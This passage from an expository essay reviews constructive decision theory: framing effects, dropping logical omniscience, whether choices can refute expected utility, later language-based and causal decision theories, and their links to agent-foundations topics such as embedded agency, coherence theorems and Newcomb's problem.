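In the constructive model, "damage" and "storm, fire or other damage" are different tests, and a person's theory need not imply that they are equivalent. Blume and colleagues suppose that the person knows that storms, fires and other damage all count as damage, but has not noticed that the list is complete. This assumption gets the inequality backwards, because if "damage" is true in every state where an item on the list is true, "damage" must be at least as probable as the list, and the broad policy pays out at least as often.

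The person's theory can reproduce the experiment only if it lacks one of those implications. Suppose she gives storm damage a probability of 0.02 and the other two items 0.01 each, and assumes that no two of them happen together. If the word "damage" makes her think only of storms and fires, she gives "damage" a probability of 0.03 and the list 0.04.

David Ahn and Haluk Ergin's axiomatic theory of framing, published in 2010, also starts from support theory. In it, a description is a way of dividing a given set of states into groups. Blume and colleagues point out that their own approach derives the states from the language instead.

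They also propose measuring framing bias by the probability a person gives to the states in which exactly one of two equivalent tests is true. But her preferences don't determine that probability, because we can represent them with a different distribution if we rescale the utilities. In the cancer example the probability was 0.5, but we could change it to 0.02 or 0.98 without altering any choice. The measure is informative only if something else determines the probabilities, such as fixed outcomes that have the same utility in every state.

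### Dropping logical omniscience

So far, everyone in the model has been logically omniscient. They may not know that 90 survivors means 10 deaths, but they recognize every equivalence that follows from logic alone. The paper gives a pair of tests that few people would match at sight:

- F: not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))
- G: (t₁ and t₂) or t₃

The three basic tests generate eight atoms, and F and G have the same truth value at all of them. Someone who satisfies cancellation must therefore be indifferent between "if F then *a* else *b*" and "if G then *a* else *b*", even if it would take her a long time to work out that F and G are equivalent.

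To relax this requirement, Blume and colleagues fix a finite list of tests that may appear in programs. A truth assignment then marks each test on the list as true or false, and it need not respect logic. If the list contains only F and G, there are four truth assignments:

| F | G | if F then *a* else *b* | if G then *a* else *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | *a* | *a* |
| true | false | *a* | *b* |
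| false | true | *b* | *a* |
| false | false | *b* | *b* |

The middle rows are logically impossible, but a person who hasn't ruled them out can prefer one program to the other. Philosophers call such cases "impossible possible worlds". If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are on the list too, there are 32 truth assignments, and ordinary logic allows only eight.

Truth assignments now replace atoms in the cancellation axiom and the theorems. The proofs hardly change, because they require only finitely many cases and a primitive choice for each. The axiom becomes weaker, because two columns of programs must match in more cases before it applies.

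An ordinary theory, however, can no longer rule out contradictions, because a truth assignment that marks every test as true, including both *t* and "not *t*", satisfies any list of tests. Blume and colleagues therefore introduce generalized theories. Each axiom requires all the tests in one set to be true in exactly the states where all the tests in another set are true. For example, {*t*, not *t*} = {false} prevents contradictions, where "false" is a special test that is true nowhere. The axiom {t₁ and t₂} = {t₂ and t₁} makes the order of the two tests irrelevant. An analyst can thus assume that a person has some logical ability without assuming that she reasons perfectly.

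Even generalized theories can't restore ordinary logic in full, because they can't guarantee that either *t* or "not *t*" is true while leaving open which. If two truth assignments satisfy the axioms of such a theory, so does a third in which a test is true only when it is true in both. So if the theory allows one assignment in which only *t* is true and another in which only "not *t*" is true, it also allows one in which neither is true.

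The model also confines mistakes to the tests. People still follow the branches of a program perfectly, so they must be indifferent between *a* and "if *t* then *a* else *a*". With randomized programs they must also do arithmetic. For example, they must be indifferent between ⅔(¼*a* + ¾*b*) + ⅓*c* and ⅙*a* + ⅚(⅗*b* + ⅖*c*), which both give *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities ⅙, ½ and ⅓. Blume and colleagues accept that real people may not be indifferent in such cases, and say that modelling this would require a different way of interpreting programs. The model also doesn't describe how someone comes to notice an equivalence. Logical induction, a theory of reasoning about unproved statements, is closer to that subject.

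Blume, Easley and Halpern consider Barton Lipman's 1999 article *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* the closest earlier work. Lipman starts with a separate preference ranking for each piece of information a person might receive. Grabiszewski (2016) explains in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* that these pieces can be logical propositions, English sentences or mathematical formulas, and that a state is any set of them. A state works like a truth assignment in which its members are true and everything else is false. However, Lipman's pieces of information don't have the grammar of tests, and he assumes complete preferences.

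Since each person has her own tests, two people can also describe the world in different languages. Blume and colleagues imagine one investor who studies price–earnings ratios and another who consults astrological tables. Neither understands the other's tests, but they can trade as long as both have primitive choices such as "buy 100 shares of Alphabet" and "sell 100 shares of Alphabet". In Savage's framework, the analyst would have to model both investors with the same set of states.

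In his 1976 agreement theorem, Robert Aumann proved that two people who share a set of states and start with the same probabilities can't end up with different probabilities for an event if those are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on). Blume and colleagues note that the result will not generally hold for people whose states differ, since they don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

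### What choices can refute

Blume and colleagues write in the abstracts of both the 2021 article and the earlier draft that an analyst could in principle test for expected utility without knowing the states or outcomes. In the article's conclusion, they add that any such test is a joint test of expected utility and an assumption about the subject. An anomalous result in an ordinary experiment counts against expected utility only if the subject understood the problem as the experimenter did, whereas in the constructive approach the analyst must be right about the subject's theory. The advantage of the constructive approach is that the assumption about the subject's theory is an explicit list of tests, which the analyst can vary.

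The analyst can also assume expected utility and test the decision maker's theory. A decision maker who takes "t₁ if and only if t₂" for granted can't care what happens if exactly one of them is true. If she prefers "if exactly one of t₁ and t₂ is true, receive $100, else nothing" to receiving nothing, her theory does not contain the equivalence. Indifference would be less informative, because she might consider the case possible in principle but assign it probability zero. Blume and colleagues suggest an extra axiom to rule out that possibility.

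An experiment can establish little when the states can be chosen freely, because any complete, transitive and monotonic ranking fits expected utility under some set of states. Grabiszewski calls a ranking monotonic if the person ranks every uncertain option strictly between its best and worst consequences, each of which she could also choose for certain. His proof gives each option a lottery over the consequences she thinks it could have, with odds that make its expected utility match its place in the ranking. Each state is then a list of one consequence for every option.

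He applies this to an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which is green or blue. The subject would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No probabilities for the three colours can explain both choices, since one requires red to be more likely than green and the other requires the reverse. Grabiszewski adds a fourth state, Z, which can have as small a probability as we like. With a probability of 0.03, his construction gives:

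| State | Probability | Red | Green | Green or blue | Red or blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 0.09 | wins | loses | loses | wins |
| Green ball | 0.09 | loses | wins | wins | loses |
| Blue ball | 0.79 | loses | loses | wins | wins |
| Z | 0.03 | wins | loses | wins | loses |
| Chance of winning | | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

No real draw could produce Z, but a confused subject might think it possible. Grabiszewski concludes that an experiment can reject expected utility only if it also includes choices that rule out every extra state of this kind.

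In constructive decision theory, the person's theory limits the extra states. If she takes it for granted that the ball has exactly one colour, and she reasons logically, her choices violate cancellation, because the pair of bets she prefers and the pair she rejects each contain one winning bet and one losing bet, whatever the colour. But if she hasn't ruled out a ball that is both red and blue, the pairs no longer match, and the same choices can fit expected utility. The experiment is therefore a joint test in the sense that Blume and colleagues describe.

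Some choices violate cancellation under every theory. A famous example by Maurice Allais can be written with tickets numbered 1 to 100. Let *t* be "the number is 11 or lower", let *a* be "receive $1 million", and let *b* be "if the number is 1, receive nothing; otherwise, receive $5 million".

| Program | Else branch: receive $1 million | Else branch: receive nothing |
|---|---|---|
| if *t* then *a* | $1 million for certain | 11% chance of $1 million |
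| if *t* then *b* | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people prefer *a* to *b* when the else branch pays $1 million, but *b* to *a* when it pays nothing. If we list the two preferred programs in one column and the two rejected ones in another, both columns contain *a* and *b* when *t* is true, and $1 million and $0 when *t* is false. The columns match at every truth assignment, including the illogical ones, so nothing the person believes or fails to notice can reconcile her choices with cancellation. The same is true if we write the gambles as randomized programs with the stated probabilities, because the total probability of each prize is the same in both columns.

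A common defence of these choices, that getting nothing feels worse after giving up a certain million, is available here only if the analyst treats the two ways of getting nothing as different primitive choices. This is because the outcome of a primitive choice depends on the state and not on the program that contains it.

The theory can therefore be tested even when the states are not fixed in advance, because of the structure of the programs. Grabiszewski's method gives each option a name and a set of consequences, and ignores what the options have in common. If people could choose only among primitive choices, every complete and transitive ranking would satisfy cancellation.

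### Representation and psychology

Even if a person's choices satisfied cancellation, she might not be calculating expected utilities. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, compare such a person to a bank machine, which we can represent as a tireless human teller. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes acquiring Moriarty's beliefs and desires while keeping his own preferences. A representation theorem would describe him as before, although he would no longer be maximizing expected utility.

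This undermines a popular argument that rational people must maximize expected utility because their preferences should obey the axioms. The theorem proves only that such people can be *represented* as maximizers. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His behaviour could still match that of a puritan who maximizes expected utility. The argument therefore also has to assume that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are the person's real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg find no evidence that this is true of human psychology. If it is instead true by definition, anyone who has beliefs and desires in this sense automatically maximizes expected utility, so the advice to do so is empty.

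They mainly target theorems that yield a nearly unique set of probabilities and utilities. The constructive theorem doesn't provide even near-uniqueness, so it is a worse guide to what a person believes. Blume and colleagues don't use it as one, and say that decision theorists don't claim their representations describe how people think. But they hope that a language close to the person's own will help to explain the effects of cognitive limits, and their account of framing depends on that hope. If the missing equivalence between living and dying is only a feature of the representation, it redescribes the choices of McNeil's respondents without explaining them.

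Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, argue that the story behind a model can be useful without being literally true. A plausible story gives us more reason to trust the model in new situations and helps us predict what will happen there. The constructive account of framing suggests testing whether the effect disappears when people are told that 90 survivors means 10 deaths. It should if they choose differently because they haven't connected the two sets of figures, but it need not if they are adding up running totals.

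## Later theories of described actions, and the bearing on agent foundations

Blume and colleagues end the 2021 article by naming three things their theory does not yet cover: plans with several steps, people who learn of tests they had never thought of, and groups whose members describe the world differently. Another gap is that a primitive choice such as "Buy 100 shares of IBM" is only a label, and an interpretation can assign it any outcome in any state. Halpern has since worked on several of these gaps, mainly with the philosopher Adam Bjorndahl and the economist Evan Piermont.

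### Actions that bring something about

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, replace the labels with actions of the form do(φ), meaning "make φ true", where φ is a statement in the same language as the tests. A policy-maker might compare do("the minimum wage is $15") with do(true), which changes nothing, or with a program that raises the wage only if the economy is healthy.

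Such an action leaves much of the outcome unspecified. A higher minimum wage, for example, might or might not reduce employment. Bjorndahl and Halpern specify the rest with a selection function, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used to interpret sentences such as "if X were true, Y would be true". For each state, the function picks the closest state in which φ holds, and the action leads there.

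What counts as closest depends on the person, and her preferences can reveal what she treats as closest. Suppose the wage is now low and jobs are plentiful. She would most like a $15 wage with plentiful jobs, but she is indifferent between do("the wage is $15") and do("the wage is $15 and jobs are scarce"). She acts as if raising the wage would make jobs scarce. Someone with the same probabilities and utilities but a different selection function could favour raising the wage.

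The theorem needs three axioms besides cancellation. First, bringing about something that is already true must be as good as doing nothing. Second, closeness must be transitive. Third, given a complete description of the present, an ambiguous action must be exactly as good as one of its more precise versions. The third axiom excludes a policy-maker who thinks job losses are a matter of chance and therefore ranks do("the wage is $15") strictly between its two precise versions. To satisfy the axiom, she needs a further test, such as "employers can absorb the cost", that settles which version she would get.

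From these axioms, Bjorndahl and Halpern derive the states, the selection function, the probabilities and the utilities. The states also serve as outcomes, since the same language describes conditions and results. Each state pairs a description of the world now with a description of the world before the action, because the value of an action can depend on what the world was like beforehand. As in the 2021 theorem, the representation works with almost any positive probabilities.

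This theory demands more of the person in other ways. Her preferences must be complete, and she must rank actions that make any given complete description of the world true, or that make one of any two such descriptions true. Ten basic tests give 1,024 descriptions and 523,776 pairs. Nobody could carry out most of these actions, so the theory brings back some of the imaginary options that made Savage's framework unrealistic. Bjorndahl and Halpern ask whether a smaller set of actions would be enough.

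### Plans with several steps

In *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern 2023), a program can also have the form "first *a*, then *b*". For example, someone can compare phoning a friend before walking to a café with walking there first and then phoning if the café is open.

A table from atoms to primitive choices can't describe such a plan, because an atom describes the world before the first step and the tests in the second step apply to the world after it. Each entry therefore becomes an instruction to do nothing, to bring about φ, or to bring about φ and then consult another table. Ringing a doorbell once and ringing it twice have different entries, so a person can prefer either one to the other.

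The theorem requires complete and transitive preferences and a version of cancellation that compares these longer entries. Its states contain trees, each with a root that describes the present and branches that lead to every description that could come next. Each branching point ranks its branches by closeness. With two basic tests, there are 96 trees for one-step plans and 31,850,496 for two-step plans. The proof gives all trees of the same depth equal probability for every person, so any difference between people has to be represented in their utilities. We therefore can't read the probabilities as a person's opinions about what her actions would do.

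Bjorndahl and Halpern concede that cancellation is "not particularly intuitive" and hope to break it into simpler axioms. In this version, cancellation also implies that people treat logically equivalent statements alike, so this version does not allow for faulty logic as the 2021 paper does.

### Causal judgments from preferences

A selection function specifies where an action leads but doesn't explain why. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) derive a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Their primitive choices are interventions that set variables to chosen values, such as "set the interest rate to 5%", and if-then-else combines them as before. Some variables, such as foreign demand, are outside anyone's control, so they can appear in tests but not in interventions.

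Suppose a central banker is indifferent between setting the interest rate to 5% and setting it to 5% while also setting unemployment to 6%. We can infer that she expects a 5% rate to produce 6% unemployment, unless she doesn't care about unemployment, in which case she would be indifferent whatever figure we added. Halpern and Piermont prove that her preferences identify the equations in her causal model, for the outside conditions she takes into account, exactly when only one added value leaves her indifferent in each case.

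Cancellation provides the utilities, as before, and four further axioms provide the causal structure. Three of them require that every intervention has a definite result, that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, and that causal influence does not run in a circle. The remaining one implies that the person is certain of the equations and uncertain only about the outside conditions. The probabilities of those conditions are still not unique, for the same reason as in the 2021 theorem.

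In a causal model, setting the interest rate and then the tax rate gives the same result as setting them in the reverse order, because both sequences replace the same two equations. With a selection function, the first action can change which states are closest, so the order can matter. Halpern and Piermont leave a theorem about sequences of interventions to future work.

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study how a person learns when she is unsure which causal model is true. In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and he ends up with −5. His model can't explain the extra snakes, so he adopts a new one and withdraws the bounty. In another example, an imaginary tribe prays every morning because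 its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They always see what they expect, so they never find out that they are wrong.

A more cautious person may suspect that she has overlooked something without knowing what. Halpern and colleagues represent this suspicion with a probability that each action will produce a surprise and a rough value for being surprised. This partly addresses the 2021 paper's problem of learning about new tests. However, the analyst has to supply her beliefs after a surprise, because they are not derived from her preferences.

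### Agents inside their world

Agent foundations is research on what it means for a reasoner, often one that is part of its own world, to believe, want and decide. It shares a subject with constructive decision theory, since both study how much of expected utility theory still holds without assuming a given list of states or perfect logic.

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game, with a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. Such a reasoner is smaller than its world, so it can't store a complete description of every way the world might be. Constructive decision theory requires less, since a person can rank a few programs that mention a few tests. But she must have the ranking before anyone can construct the states, and the theory doesn't explain how she forms it.

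The theory also treats the truth of a test as independent of what the person does. The program "if I will buy IBM today, then do nothing, else buy IBM" has a table like any other, but carrying it out would make the result of its own test wrong. A person's theory contains only tests, so it can't express that this test is true exactly when the program she carries out buys IBM.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related puzzle, in which an agent that can prove theorems about its own code must choose between $5 and $10. If it takes the $5, the sentence "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because the "if" part is false. An agent that acts on a proof of this sentence may take the $5 and so make the sentence true. A selection function would give "if it takes the $10" a more sensible meaning. But Bjorndahl and Halpern extract that function from preferences, so an agent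 that is still working out what to prefer can't use it.

### Limited logical ability

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues study how a reasoner with limited logical ability should improve, a question the 2021 paper does not address. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. If we treat these probabilities as prices for bets, no trader using an efficient method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For increasingly distant digits of π that no efficient method can predict, the probability of a 7 should approach 10%.

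Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extend this idea to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses that recommend options and promise rewards. It must keep testing each efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those whose recommendations yield the promised rewards.

Both theories constrain a long series of judgments but put little constraint on any one of them. Cancellation, by contrast, can reveal an inconsistency in a single set of rankings, but someone could satisfy it forever without ever learning even the simplest equivalence.

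### Do expected-utility theorems constrain behaviour?

A common argument in agent foundations is that capable agents will maximize expected utility, because otherwise they would make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function if utility can depend on entire histories. We can give utility 1 to whatever history an agent's behaviour produces and 0 to every other, which makes the agent a perfect maximizer.

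Shah's construction treats each history as an indivisible option, and cancellation is similarly weak when people choose only among primitive choices. So how much the axioms constrain choice depends on how finely we describe the options.

Another example is *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), which concerns preferences that depend on what would have happened otherwise. A doctor, for instance, may value a patient's survival more if the patient would have died untreated. Such preferences satisfy the standard axioms if we describe each option by the results of every possible treatment, not only by the result that occurs. This answers critics who had objected that the preferences violate the axioms and can be intransitive.

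Elliott Thornley raises a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that the theorems assume complete preferences and don't show that incomplete ones lead to losses. Suppose a person has two utility functions. Option *a* is worth 3 under one and 2 under the other, a slightly worse version of *a* is worth 2 and 1, and *b* is worth 1 and 3. She prefers *a* to its worse version but can't rank *b* against either. She might therefore trade *a* for *b* and then *b* for the worse version of *a*. Thornley replies that she can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

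The 2021 theorem supports Thornley in one respect, since it represents incomplete preferences without treating them as a mistake. Blume and colleagues also defend cancellation because expected utility requires it, not because it protects against losses. But Thornley's rule concerns a series of choices, and the 2021 theorem covers only a single choice. The 2023 theorem covers plans with several steps but assumes complete preferences, so neither theorem applies to the person in this example.

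### Newcomb's problem

In constructive decision theory, a program affects the world only through the primitive choices in its table, and nobody else reads it. In other theories, the world can respond to the program itself. In program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced, players in a game submit programs that can read one another. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma.

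Newcomb's problem also involves someone who, in effect, reads the agent. The agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and another that always contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Blume and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but we can write it in their language in more than one way.

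| Option | Box is full | Box is empty | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

First, let the test be "the box is full", so that taking one box becomes "if the box is full then $1,000,000 else $0". The axioms for fixed outcomes require the person to rank sums of money the same way whether the box is full or empty. If she prefers more money, taking both boxes is better in each case, and therefore better overall by independence and transitivity.

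If the test is instead "the prediction is right", neither option is better in both cases, so the axioms no longer determine her choice. If she values money in proportion to its amount and thinks the prediction is 99% likely to be right, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

No consistent theory, meaning a set of tests, can make these two descriptions equivalent. The two programs for taking one box match only if the box is full exactly when the prediction is right, while those for taking both boxes match only if it is full exactly when the prediction is wrong. The relation between the tests depends on what she chooses, and the language can't express that dependence.

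We could instead make "take one box" and "take both boxes" primitive choices, with "the box is full" as the only test. Cancellation then permits either preference. Suppose she prefers one box because she thinks the closed box is 99% likely to be full if she takes one and 1% likely if she takes both. The representation must use a single probability for "the box is full". If that probability is ½, then when the box is full, taking one box must have a utility of 1,980,000 and taking both only 20,020. The formula reproduces her choice but makes it look as though she dislikes the extra $1,000. Karni's theory lets probabilities depend on what a person does, so it would not have to distort her utilities.

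Halpern and Piermont's interventions make the disagreement easier to locate. If a person's character determines both the prediction and her choice, intervening on the choice doesn't change what is in the box, so someone who cares only about money should take both boxes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, the agent considers a change further back, asking what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere, including in the predictor's model of it. That change also affects what is in the box, so the agent takes one box.

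In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this conclusion, using a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. He argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, and by that standard taking one box is better. Under the constructive axioms, however, a person who has seen a full box is choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, so taking both is better, as Schwarz argues.

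In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes a formal way to compare how well decision theories perform. We imagine getting a whole population to follow a theory, perhaps through education, and look at the results. Under certain assumptions, the best theory is one under which people maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. In Newcomb's problem, the comparison would depend on whether the education came before or after the prediction.
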